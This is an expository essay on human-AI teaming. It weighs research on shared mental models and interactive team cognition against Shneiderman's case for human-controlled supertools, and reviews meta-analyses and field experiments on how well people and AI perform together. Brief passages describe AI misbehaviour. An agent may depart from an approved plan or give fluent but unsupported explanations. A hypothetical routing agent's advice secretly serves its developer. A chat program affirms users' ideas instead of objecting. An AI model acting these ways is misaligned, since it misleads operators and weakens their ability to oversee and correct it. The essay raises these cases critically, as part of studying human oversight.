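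People learn what their colleagues can do by working with them. Software could instead start with a profile, a set of data about each person's traits and skills. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) reports an experiment in which teams of three people disposed of bombs in an online simulation. AI systems, rather than a hidden human playing the part, advised them by text message. The researchers used profiles to estimate each team's potential, both for the task and for teamwork. Teams with more potential rated their own teamwork more highly, and much of this depended on how well they had performed. They also rated the AI adviser more highly, but performance did not significantly affect that rating. A team's opinion of its adviser may therefore depend more on the team than on the advice. The experiment did not show that profiles make an adviser more useful, and earlier laboratory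 work had not conclusively shown that agents perform better when they can reason about other people's minds.

### Agreement about the task

A person and a machine can have the same information about a job but use it differently. Suppose the coastguard learns that the missing crew had a life raft, so they have probably drifted further than assumed. The operator now thinks the list of search areas is out of date, but the agent continues to follow it. Because both have the same list, a questionnaire about its contents would give them a perfect similarity score despite this difference.

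Lindley and colleagues argued that this problem grows when people work with agents over weeks and leave plans and instructions in shared files, which remain even as their relevance changes. They described a cycle in which collaborators build an understanding, act on it, drift apart and have to rebuild it. They based this account on earlier research, interviews and observations with two teams, and their own use of agents, but have not yet tested it. They did cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that giving agents background files raised costs and did not generally improve their success.

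People usually repair such differences by talking, but language models may be poor at this. Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that models did less than people to establish common ground in conversation and appeared to presume it instead. Disagreement may also help. In one study that Andrews and colleagues reviewed, human teams that argued through their differences developed more similar mental models, while simply building on one another's ideas was not significantly linked to similarity. An agent that always agrees with its operator would deprive her of those arguments.

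### A software pilot in a crew of three

The Synthetic Teammate Project tried to make a machine a full member of a crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports on its work between 2011 and 2016. In the project's simulation, three people fly a drone and photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls height and speed, and the photographer takes the pictures. To coordinate well at each target, the navigator first tells the pilot about any limits on height and speed. The pilot and photographer then agree on settings that suit the camera, and the photographer confirms a good picture so that the pilot can move on. In the project's experiments, a software agent acted as the pilot and exchanged text messages with two people in the other roles.

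*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten crews whose pilot was a software agent, ten whose pilot was a human novice, and ten whose pilot was an experimenter expert at the task and at coordinating with the others. Over a whole mission, crews with the software pilot performed about as well as crews with a novice, but they processed individual targets less efficiently. Crews with the expert pilot performed best.

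The crews' messages help explain the difference. Researchers distinguish pushing information (sending it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). Shared mental model theory predicts that good teammates will anticipate each other's needs, as a pilot does when pushing information. Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that crews with the software pilot pushed and pulled less than all-human crews. Across all the crews, those that pushed more tended to have better awareness of the situation.

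The software pilot could fly the aircraft and hold a simple exchange, but it was worse at giving the others what they needed in time. This is consistent with an overview of the field by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, which concluded that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination and communication. But the project compared one program with a few dozen crews in one simulation, and the agent's limited language makes it a poor guide to what current systems could do in the same role.

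### Team cognition as interaction

Cooke and others concluded from research on crews like these that researchers should look at how team members interact, not whether their mental models match. Their theory, interactive team cognition, holds that a team's thinking takes place in its members' interactions: the messages they send, the order they send them in, and how they adjust when something goes wrong. The operator and the captain might have few links in common on a concept map and still run a good search if each tells the other the right thing at the right time. Researchers should therefore study the team as a whole, for example by asking its members to answer questions together. Cooke argued for this approach in 2004, but Andrews and colleagues noted in 2022 that very few studies had used it.

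Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, applied the theory to software that recommends decisions. They defined "teamness" as the extent to which a person and a machine interact to produce results that nobody can split into separate contributions. On this view, the machine doesn't need a distinct role, and the person doesn't need to see it as a teammate. They argued that many critics who want AI to be only a tool confuse how a person perceives a machine with how the two work together, but acknowledged that the critics' warnings about misleading expectations had some basis.

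This lets researchers study coordination without first deciding what the machine is, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is a teammate. A ship's navigator who checks a radar screen against a chart also reaches conclusions that nobody could divide between her and her instruments. If that counts as teamness, skilled people using good tools have it too.

The software pilot doesn't settle the argument between the two theories either. Its weakness appeared in its messages, which fits Cooke's theory, but a proponent of shared models could reply that it sent too few because it had no model of what the photographer needed. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to change when the pilot sends information while keeping its knowledge the same, and then do the reverse.

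### Agents that keep changing

A crew can get used to a software pilot because it behaves similarly from one mission to the next. Newer agents, which run on language models and plan long sequences of actions themselves, may be less consistent. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) argued that such agents require researchers to rethink how teams form, coordinate, maintain themselves and train, and it extended Endsley's concept of awareness to include these agents. Lou, Lu and colleagues went further in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) and asked whether shared awareness would still keep a team together.

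They identified three sources of uncertainty, illustrated here by a future routing agent that plans the whole search. The agent may revise its plan partway through a flight, so the operator cannot know the full path when she approves it. It may write a fluent summary of why it ruled out a bay, and she may have no easy way to tell whether the evidence supports the summary. Finally, the developer may update the model, or the agent's memory of past searches may change its priorities, so the agent may make different choices next month.

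Theories of team awareness assume that people who keep sharing information will come to agree. Lou and colleagues argued that with such agents, continued sharing could instead lead to greater disagreement. The operator might trust the agent because its explanations are fluent, and each update might widen a difference that neither has noticed. The two could agree about the present situation while the operator loses control over what happens next.

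They therefore proposed studying "projection congruence", or how closely a person and an AI agree in the futures they predict and the weight they give to competing goals. The operator and the agent may agree on where the storm is and which areas remain. But the agent may plan to save fuel to finish the list, while she would rather use it for a second look at the inlet. To measure this, a researcher would need the agent to record what it attends to, its estimate of what the operator wants, and the possible futures it is evaluating. The comparison would have to cover a range of possible outcomes and run over many sessions.

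Lou and colleagues offered an argument and a list of research questions but did not test whether shared awareness breaks down in this way. Part of the problem is older than they suggest. The players in Marvin's game lost money because an update changed which cases the machine got wrong, even though Marvin had no goals or plans. An organisation can limit that kind of change by keeping one version of the agent throughout an operation and testing the next before anyone relies on it.

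It is harder to limit what an agent does in the middle of a long task. Human teammates also improvise, but Lou and colleagues pointed out that shared norms and accountability constrain them. An agent does not have the same constraints, so the people who deploy it have to decide how far it may depart from the plan the operator approved.

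## The case for supertools under human control

Ben Shneiderman advises people who deploy such agents to stop treating them as members of the crew. He wants the operator to direct a machine that does much of the work automatically, and to be able to see, change and undo what it does. He has held a version of this view since at least 1997, when he publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes looked forward to software agents that would take the initiative based on knowledge of their users' interests. In a 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman recalled arguing instead for software that users could understand and control. He still favours direct manipulation, in which the screen shows the things a person can act on, the person chooses an action, and the result appears at once. Dragging a file to the trash is an everyday example. A program that automatically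 deleted files it classified as no longer needed would be closer to Maes's idea.

### Two axes in place of one

The ten levels of automation form a single scale, on which more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) called this trade-off unnecessary and admitted that his own textbook had repeated it. His slides for an Air Force workshop on human-AI teaming, *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), show that the textbook's advice to designers changed from balancing automation and human control in the 1986 edition to ensuring human control while increasing automation in the 2016 edition.

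Shneiderman replaced the line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, which divide designs into four regions. Airbags and anti-lock brakes have high automation and low human control, because nobody could act in time. Playing the piano and riding a bicycle are the reverse, because people want to master them. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. The region that is high on both suits complex tasks that engineers don't yet understand well, and he wants designers to aim for it often, though not always. A phone camera, for example, sets the aperture and corrects for shaking hands, while the photographer previews the picture, chooses the moment, and can touch the screen to move the focus.

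His most detailed example is patient-controlled analgesia, in which a patient, for example after surgery, decides when to receive more pain medication. The table shows four designs for delivering the drug, with the names that Shneiderman (2021) used in a talk.

| Design | Human control | Automation | What sets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine drip bag | Low | Low | The bag delivers a fixed amount regularly |
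| Automatic dispenser | Low | High | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| Patient-guided dispenser | High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger, within fixed limits |
| Patient-guided and clinician-monitored system | High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine chooses a dose to suit the patient and the disease |

The automatic dispenser's sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The patient-guided dispenser solves this by letting the patient trigger a dose. Because a patient could take too much, it typically blocks another dose for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours. The clinician-monitored system keeps the trigger and gives patients an explanation of why the limits matter. It also connects hundreds of pumps to a hospital control center, where staff deal with power failures and review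 the records.

Some of the old trade-off survives in this example. The patient-guided dispenser lets the patient control the size and timing of the dose. In the clinician-monitored system, the machine calculates the dose, so the patient has less control over it, although the staff have more control over the system as a whole. The human control axis combines different people's control over different decisions. Shneiderman's plan for cars has the same problem. He expects them eventually to need less control from the driver and more from regional centers that manage thousands of cars, as air traffic controllers manage aircraft. Such a car could score high on human control even if its driver had very little.

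A single line still works well for one decision at one moment, since the drone either needs the operator's approval to turn or it doesn't. The two axes are more useful for describing a whole system, where designers can automate some decisions and leave others to people. The Next Web (2022) quoted Shneiderman himself as saying that designers can combine high automation for some tasks with high human control for creative tasks and matters of personal preference. The model by Parasuraman and colleagues already allowed such mixtures because it separated four functions. Shneiderman thought the model still implied that full automation is the goal, which seems unfair because it lets a designer stop at any point.

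Unlike the ten levels, the two axes show how easily a person can reverse what the machine has done. A phone camera focuses first and shows the result afterward, which would put it at about level 7. But the photographer can correct the focus with one touch, and a spoiled picture usually does no harm. A drone that turned away from the missing boat would also be at level 7, but people could die because of the lost time. Shneiderman wanted designers to consider the consequences of mistakes and whether people can reverse them.

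Researchers have no agreed way to score a product on either axis. Shneiderman said that they needed objective measures, and without them readers of his work have rated the same kinds of product differently. Tong rated a word processor with a spell-checker low on both automation and control, while Shneiderman used spell checking as an example of automation that preserves the user's control. A review of his book placed the Da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon operates from a console, at high control and low automation, but Shneiderman counts it among the successes of combining high levels of both.

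### Four pairs of metaphors

His 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, turns the framework into advice about the metaphors designers have in mind. It sets out four pairs, and he prefers the second metaphor in each. *Book Review* (2022), published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, found considerable overlap between the pairs, but each suggests a somewhat different change to a design.

- **Intelligent agents and supertools.** An intelligent agent is software intended to think like a person, while a supertool extends what its user can do. The user of a supertool gets options and settings to adjust instead of one finished answer. For example, a navigation program can show several routes and let the driver choose.
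- **Teammates and tele-bots.** A tele-bot is a machine that a person operates from a distance, though it may handle many of its own movements. Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from the 2022 book, counted drones as tele-bots even when they hover, follow chosen waypoints or return to base automatically. The designer's main job is to give the operator good pictures and precise controls.
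- **Assured autonomy and control centers.** Assured autonomy means giving people confidence in advance that a machine can be left to work by itself. In a control center, people watch the machines as they work, step in when necessary, and can later trace what led to an error. The designer therefore has to build the displays and the records along with the machine.
- **Social robots and active appliances.** A social robot has a humanlike appearance or manner. An active appliance, such as a dishwasher, lets a person choose a setting and then follows it. For older people, Shneiderman suggested small dishwashers built into or beside the dinner table in place of a robot that carries the plates to the kitchen.

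For the search drone, this advice calls for a continuous display of both drones, the storm and the areas still to search, in addition to route previews, a cancel switch and a record of approvals. A slider could let the operator give more weight to fuel or to coverage and watch the suggested routes change. The screen would confirm each command and report when the drone had completed it. The record would also include the weather data and the routes she turned down, so that investigators could reconstruct a bad decision.

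The design would also include interlocks, which block an action when it would be dangerous. On a jet, pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. An oven that cleans itself with intense heat keeps its door locked while it is hot. Interlocks take control away from the person, but Shneiderman regards excessive human control as a danger too, and he approves of breath-test devices that stop a drunk driver from starting a car. He accepts that a machine should sometimes override a person, provided that people can understand and predict when it will.

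Researchers on the teaming side could accept nearly all of this, since it provides the observability and directability that Christoffersen and Woods wanted. The two camps would differ more over additions such as software that holds back a message when the operator seems busy. In *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans*, Gerhard Fischer, a computer scientist who shares many of Shneiderman's aims, separated adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour using a model of the user, from adaptable systems, which users change themselves. The software that holds back messages is adaptive, and an adaptable alternative would be a setting that lets the operator silence routine messages herself.

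### Responsibility

Shneiderman's most basic argument against machine teammates is that computers are not responsible for anything. No legal system holds them liable, and he doesn't expect that to change. He pointed out that Neil Armstrong was in charge of the Moon landing, although the lunar module had plenty of automation, and that nobody should call the module his partner. By his account, the US Air Force changed its term for drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" to make responsibility clear. Many of the pilots work in Nevada, far from their drones, and suffer psychological trauma similar to that of pilots in war zones.

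Shneiderman is right that a court would not hold a machine liable, but it doesn't follow that a machine cannot belong to a team. A court would not hold a search dog liable for a failed search either, and handlers still speak of the dog and themselves as a team. His conclusion follows only if every member of a team must be able to answer for its actions, which most definitions of a team don't require.

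His practical conclusion is easier to defend. People who must answer for what a machine does need to be able to anticipate it, which is a good reason for previews and clear displays, whether the machine is called a tool or a teammate. This need also implies a limit on how much responsibility an organisation can fairly assign. An operator with two seconds to veto a maneuver she doesn't understand may be legally responsible for it, but she has little control over it.

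Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson raised a related objection in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argued that words such as "collaboration" and "co-workers" suggest that the parties have similar status as agents capable of comparable kinds of action, when the systems are commercial products that somebody designed. In their view, respecting human dignity and being open about what a machine is may require a sharp distinction between real peers and imitations.

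The difference in status is clearest in who sets the goals. The routing agent may find its own way around the storm, but the coastguard chose the areas it must search, and the developer decided what makes one route better than another. Suppose the developer also leases the drones and has set the agent to prefer routes that cause less wear. The operator might believe that the agent shares her goals, even though part of its advice serves the developer's leasing business. A human colleague can also put someone else's interests first, but the operator can ask her about it, and the colleague may object to the policy herself.

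Calling the agent a tool doesn't remove this problem. A map with sliders also reflects its maker's choices about what to measure and which options to offer. Shneiderman's designs would help only if they let the operator see and change the priorities behind the routes. The concern about goals therefore supports open settings and disclosure more directly than calling the agent a tool or a teammate.

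### Imitating people

Shneiderman also argues that the teammate metaphor leads designers to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford had shown that people respond socially to computers designed to resemble people. Many designers inferred that they should build such computers. Shneiderman named this inference "Nass's fallacy" because the experiments had not tested whether another kind of design might work better. He noted with approval that Nass, writing with Groom, later concluded that robots fail as teammates.

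He gives the example of a team that designed a rescue robot to send its operators text messages describing what its camera saw. A photograph would have given them more detail and reached them faster. The Synthetic Teammate Project's software pilot also communicated by text message and may be open to the same criticism. An engineer who set out to build a tool might have put each target's height and speed limits on a display the whole crew could see, so nobody had to ask for them.

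However, one clumsy design shows only that designers can take the metaphor too literally. Most of Klein and colleagues' requirements for a machine team player concern its behavior, and a machine can give a warning before it drops out without having a face or a conversational manner. Shneiderman agreed that the word "teammate" can mislead designers but does not always do so. He allowed for "combined designs" that put limited and proven features of the teammate approach into devices that people operate.

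A display works well for information its designers expected, such as a target's speed limit, but messages in ordinary language can also convey things they didn't expect. If the photographer notices an unmarked fishing boat near the target and wants the pilot to pass on the other side, there may be no button for that, but she can say so in a sentence. In 2021, Shneiderman listed algorithms, databases, sensors, displays and physical power as the distinctive strengths of computers. Language models have since made ordinary language a strength too, though their reliability is still uneven.

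### Accountability and accidents

A separate argument concerns what people come to believe about machines. Shneiderman cited Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warned that people may become emotionally attached to humanlike robots, expect them to take responsibility, and use them in unsuitable ways. The legal argument does not depend on such beliefs, since a court could hold an operator liable even if she sincerely thought the machine shared the blame. Unlike the legal argument, this one can be tested by experiment. Experimenters have compared how carefully people check a machine's work, and whom they blame for its mistakes, depending on what the machine is called.

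Shneiderman's remedy is to put the equivalent of a flight recorder in every robot and have outside bodies investigate failures, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does. A recorder can show whether the software proposed a route and who approved it. Investigators would still have to decide whether the operator had enough time and information to judge the proposal, so the recording needs to include what she could see on her display as well as what she pressed.

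Shneiderman based much of his case on accidents. He blamed an "autonomy-first" approach for sudden stock market crashes, failures of missile systems in the second Iraq War, fatal accidents with self-driving cars, and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The Boeing crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, were his main example of excessive automation. In each, a program designed to prevent stalls received readings from a faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Shneiderman noted that the program could fail because of one bad sensor, that the manual did not describe it, and that Boeing had not trained pilots to switch it off.

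The crashes strongly support his advice on displays and overrides, but they are weak evidence against machine teammates. The program was hidden, and the pilots may not have known it existed, so they had no chance to overestimate it as a colleague. Researchers who want machines to be good team players would condemn it for much the same reasons, because it neither showed the crew what it was doing nor let them direct it. The crashes also involved ordinary engineering failures, such as relying on a single sensor, that could make any kind of system dangerous.

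Tesla's Autopilot, another of his examples, is closer to the argument about words. Shneiderman reported the criticism that the name may encourage drivers to pay less attention, even though the company tells them to keep supervising the car. But "autopilot" is the name of familiar aircraft equipment, and few people would call it a colleague. If the name does mislead drivers, it does so by overstating what the car can do, and a manufacturer could do the same with a word for a tool, perhaps especially "supertool".

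His list of accidents in which automation failed also gives no estimate of how many accidents automation prevented or how many occurred because people were in control. Shneiderman acknowledged elsewhere that people make deadly mistakes, and he recommended collision avoidance in cars for that reason. The accidents show that hidden or poorly supervised automation can kill, but they can't show that a design with more human control would have been safer overall.

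### Successful products

Shneiderman's last argument is that the products people adopt are usually tools. Cameras, dishwashers, pacemakers and web search have made people far more capable, though we don't call them teammates. The Bloomberg Terminal, a screen and keyboard for financial data, shows its users a great deal of information and leaves the decisions to them. More than 300,000 people subscribe at $20,000 a year each, which comes to more than $6 billion a year. But humanlike robots have succeeded mainly as entertainment, crash-test dummies and medical mannequins.

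This is a reasonable warning to anyone investing in a humanlike robot, but its examples are selective. Bulldozers and microscopes succeeded at jobs for which nobody had proposed a machine teammate, so their success is weak evidence of which approach would do better on jobs where people have to coordinate closely with a machine. A fairer test would give the same job to people using a well-designed tool and people working with a well-designed teammate. Shneiderman's argument in these texts rests on examples, and in a 2020 commentary he said he expected others to challenge his ideas and test them with research.

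Shneiderman's categories are also flexible enough to include most successful products. He classes a pacemaker as an active appliance, but he also used it as an example of high automation and low human control, since patients don't approve each heartbeat. It counts as a success for his side mainly because it doesn't resemble a person. In 2021 he wrote that talkative tutoring programs with humanlike characters had given way to online courses that students clicked through at their own pace. Chatbots have since become mass products that people use largely through conversation. Shneiderman could call chatbots supertools too, but if a product gets that label because it succeeds, the success of supertools is no longer evidence for his argument.

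### When time or attention runs short

The main objection to Shneiderman's framework is that people can't always use the control a design offers. He accepted this for jobs that need rapid action, and in 2020 he listed defensive weapons, along with airbags and pacemakers, as systems that leave no time for a person to intervene. The following year he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defense is strong. These statements may be compatible if commanders decide when to switch a weapon on and what it may fire at, but they would then control the rules rather than each shot.

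*Human-controllable AI* (2025), which adopts Shneiderman's two axes, gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before anyone could react. A trader with a stop button, full logs and an excellent display might still have no influence on the outcome in those first seconds. Trades can be reversed, unlike missile launches, and Shneiderman noted that market managers with adequate records can often repair the damage afterward.

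Attention also limits control, even when no decision is urgent. Suppose the hospital control center watches 300 pumps and each one raises a question every four hours. The staff would answer 75 questions an hour, or more than one a minute. They could automate the routine answers, but that would reduce their control over those answers and leave them the monitoring work that Bainbridge described. Shneiderman acknowledged that keeping people vigilant and preserving their skills were among the difficult questions that remained.

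The objection weakens the claim that a designer can raise both automation and control as far as desired. HFES's reviewer described Shneiderman's aim more modestly, as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. Even then, a supervisor's attention is limited. Fischer's view that design has "no optimal solutions", only trade-offs to examine in particular settings, seems closer to what a pump manufacturer would face. He also warned that powerful tools take effort to learn and that people may rely on them too much. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later account of the framework, also emphasised context, including when an action must be quick and where people most need to learn.

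### Subordinates and initiative

Supporters of teaming can also accept that people should be in charge, as a fighter pilot would be in charge of loyal wingman drones. If a teammate can be a subordinate, then Shneiderman's demand for human control doesn't rule out machine teammates.

This reply works against the claim that teammates must be equal in rank, but less well against Evans, Robbins and Bryson, because "similar status" can also refer to the kind of being each party is. A junior sailor and an admiral differ greatly in rank, but both can form intentions, object to an order and take responsibility for obeying it. A drone that takes orders differs from the sailor in more than rank. That difference matters a great deal if the word "teammate" suggests that the drone has obligations to the crew, and much less if it only means that the drone reports its plans and adjusts to theirs.

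Some roboticists want to keep open the possibility that machines acting in the physical world can be teammates. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022), a largely favourable review of Shneiderman's book, Angelique Taylor, who designs robotic systems for hospitals, objected to his picture of computers as only tools. She argued that some jobs need robots. Her main example was surgery with the Da Vinci system, which works through smaller incisions than a surgeon could use unaided. She also argued that the right amount of human control depends on the setting, and that rapid, repetitive factory work may need high automation with little human control. Shneiderman also admires the Da Vinci system but calls it a tele-bot, so the example shows that physical machines are valuable, not that they are teammates.

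The two sides disagree more sharply over initiative. *Can AI Make the Team?*, in Communications of the ACM, presents both views. Kartik Talamadupula, who leads AI work at a company that sells software for mixed human and AI workforces, said that a robotic agent needs greater autonomy to be a true member of a team, and that in harsh places such as the deep sea it may sometimes have to make all the decisions. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought it was a mistake to call AI a partner and preferred to treat it as a powerful tool whose advice people should weigh carefully. He added that people can trust AI too much or too little, and that some doctors disregard its advice too readily.

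Shneiderman's own examples include machines that must do some things without waiting for a person. He praised NASA's Mars rovers for combining high automation with high human control, since dozens of people direct them from California. But Mars can be more than 100 million miles away, and a radio signal takes about nine minutes to travel that far. If a rover reached the edge of a cliff, its operators would find out nine minutes later, and their order to stop would take another nine minutes to arrive. The rover therefore has sensors that detect a drop and software that avoids it. The operators choose where the rover should go and what risks it may take, and its software controls when it stops.

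The search drone would need similar software if it lost its radio link over the inlet. Shneiderman would want the operator to choose beforehand whether it should return to base, circle or finish the area, and to see that choice on her screen throughout the flight. A teaming researcher might want the drone to work out which of these would help most, given its remaining fuel and what the second drone was doing. The drone would be easier to predict if the operator chose in advance, but one that decided for itself could respond to events she had not foreseen.

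## Whether people working with machines do better

Both camps say their approach gets better results. Shneiderman points to the many tools people have adopted, while Talamadupula told Communications of the ACM that companies must plan for human-machine teaming for their AI prototypes to deliver business value. Hundreds of experiments have measured how well people perform with AI, and whether they do better depends heavily on what researchers compare them with.

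### Two baselines

Researchers call it augmentation when a person does a task better with an AI than alone. They call it synergy when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an earlier study in which people detected fake hotel reviews and classified pictures of birds. The interface, participant pool and AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

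| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the person | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points better | 4 points worse |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points better | 9 points better |

On the hotel reviews, the AI helped people a great deal, but they would have done even better by accepting all of its answers. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever a person's final answer differed from the AI's, exactly one of them was right. People must therefore have replaced more right answers than wrong ones. If they overruled the AI on 20 of every 100 reviews, for example, they changed 12 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 8 of its 27 mistakes.

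Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are weak at a task are also poor at telling when the machine is wrong. People were better than the AI at classifying birds, so they may also have been better at choosing which of its answers to accept. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody tested it directly.

Synergy is the right standard when an organisation is free to use the machine alone. But if the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital needs to know only whether the AI improves the doctor's diagnoses. Even when the AI is more accurate on average, a person may be worth including if they catch a few of the most serious errors.

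### Deciding and creating

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because some experiments measured accuracy and others measured quality or error, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

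People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74 percent of people without it. However, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, where the combination did worse by 0.27. On tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, with only 34 results and a confidence interval from -0.09 to 0.48. Tong describes this as a "performance paradox" with positive synergy in content creation, which is more than the data support.

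Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI than decision-making does. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the software. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

Relative ability mattered even more than the type of task. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but where the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average. This counts against both camps' advice to make a machine's reasoning visible, although the explanations in these experiments may have been poorer than the displays either camp has in mind.

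The article in Communications of the ACM reported the overall loss soon after Oren Etzioni's argument that AI is a powerful tool and not a partner. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is roughly the arrangement Etzioni recommends. The loss therefore counts against careful use of a tool at least as much as against teammates, though a reader might take it as evidence for his view. On accuracy alone, it favours leaving the person out whenever the machine is better, which neither camp advocates.

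### The same test with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments predates today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using software agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Their October 26, 2026 release combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

The pattern was much the same. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Better AI may not make synergy easier to reach, because it also raises the score the combination has to beat.

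The second figure rests on much less data than the first. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20. The gain over people alone may be overstated, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

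Combinations did better against both baselines when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, which the 2024 analysis did not find. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they examined one feature at a time and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Experiments that divided the work may also have had easier tasks or more skilled participants, which could account for some of the difference.

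Automating the review adds uncertainty. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 83 percent of the decisions about which papers to include. It found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

### A colleague or a program

Neither meta-analysis compares an AI with a human colleague, a comparison that matters for deciding whether an AI can be called a teammate. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The journal version analyses all 791 professionals who finished the workshop, while the working paper counted only the 776 who also completed the surveys.

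Between May and July 2024, the researchers randomly assigned these employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat program based on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, like the company's own small product teams. The employees developed ideas for real problems in their own business units during a one-day online workshop. Expert judges rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from. The table gives the gain in quality, measured in standard deviations, and the share of proposals that ranked in the top tenth of all submissions.

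| Condition | Proposals | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | Baseline | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised average quality by 0.15, which was not statistically significant. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals. They were clearly ahead of people working alone without AI, but the evidence that they beat people working alone with AI was borderline (p = 0.06), and their lead over pairs without AI could easily be due to chance.

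The program also did some of what a colleague from another department does. Technical staff working alone without it proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used it. People who worked alone with AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement (0.46) than pairs without AI (0.27).

Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that AI can act as a "cybernetic teammate". AI added 0.37 for a person working alone but only 0.15 for a pair. They attributed the difference to AI substituting for a missing colleague, and estimated that this accounted for about 60 percent of its benefit to people working alone. They call this estimate indicative. The difference could also arise because almost any aid may help a weaker group more than a stronger one. A good handbook on the other department's methods might have helped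 people alone more than pairs, and people can enjoy using a new tool without regarding it as company.

Pairs working without AI were better at choosing among their own ideas. Each person or pair wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for participants with AI. The researchers suggest this is because a chat program tends to affirm what people propose, while a colleague objects. Participants with AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five were better to begin with.

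The experiment cannot show synergy because the judges never scored the program's own unedited answer to the brief. In many of the proposals written with AI, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the program, so its answer alone might have scored well. The groups with AI also had an extra hour of training in how to use it. Procter & Gamble made gifts to Harvard Business School during the research, and one author had earlier been a paid consultant to the company, though the researchers say they kept full independence.

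### A partner that acts

The program at Procter & Gamble answered when somebody typed a prompt, but Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI much more freedom. They recruited 2,234 people online and paired each with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could see the shared workspace, send messages, write and edit text, choose or generate pictures, and do everything else its partner could except submit the advertisement. Every ten seconds, the platform prompted it to act or wait.

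People working with an agent produced 50 percent more advertisements per person than people working with another person, but two people together produced about a third more than one person with an agent. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text from human-AI pairs 0.32 higher than the text from human pairs, and the images 0.14 lower. The texts from human-AI pairs were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of pair did not differ significantly in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report.

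People working with an agent sent 56 percent more messages than people working with another person, and they made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves. A larger share of their messages was about the task, and a smaller share was friendly conversation. Among people with an agent, those who wrote in a more businesslike style tended to produce better advertisements. Pairs of people tended to produce more advertisements when they had more friendly conversation. Ju and Aral did not assign styles, so people who were better at the job may simply have written more businesslike messages.

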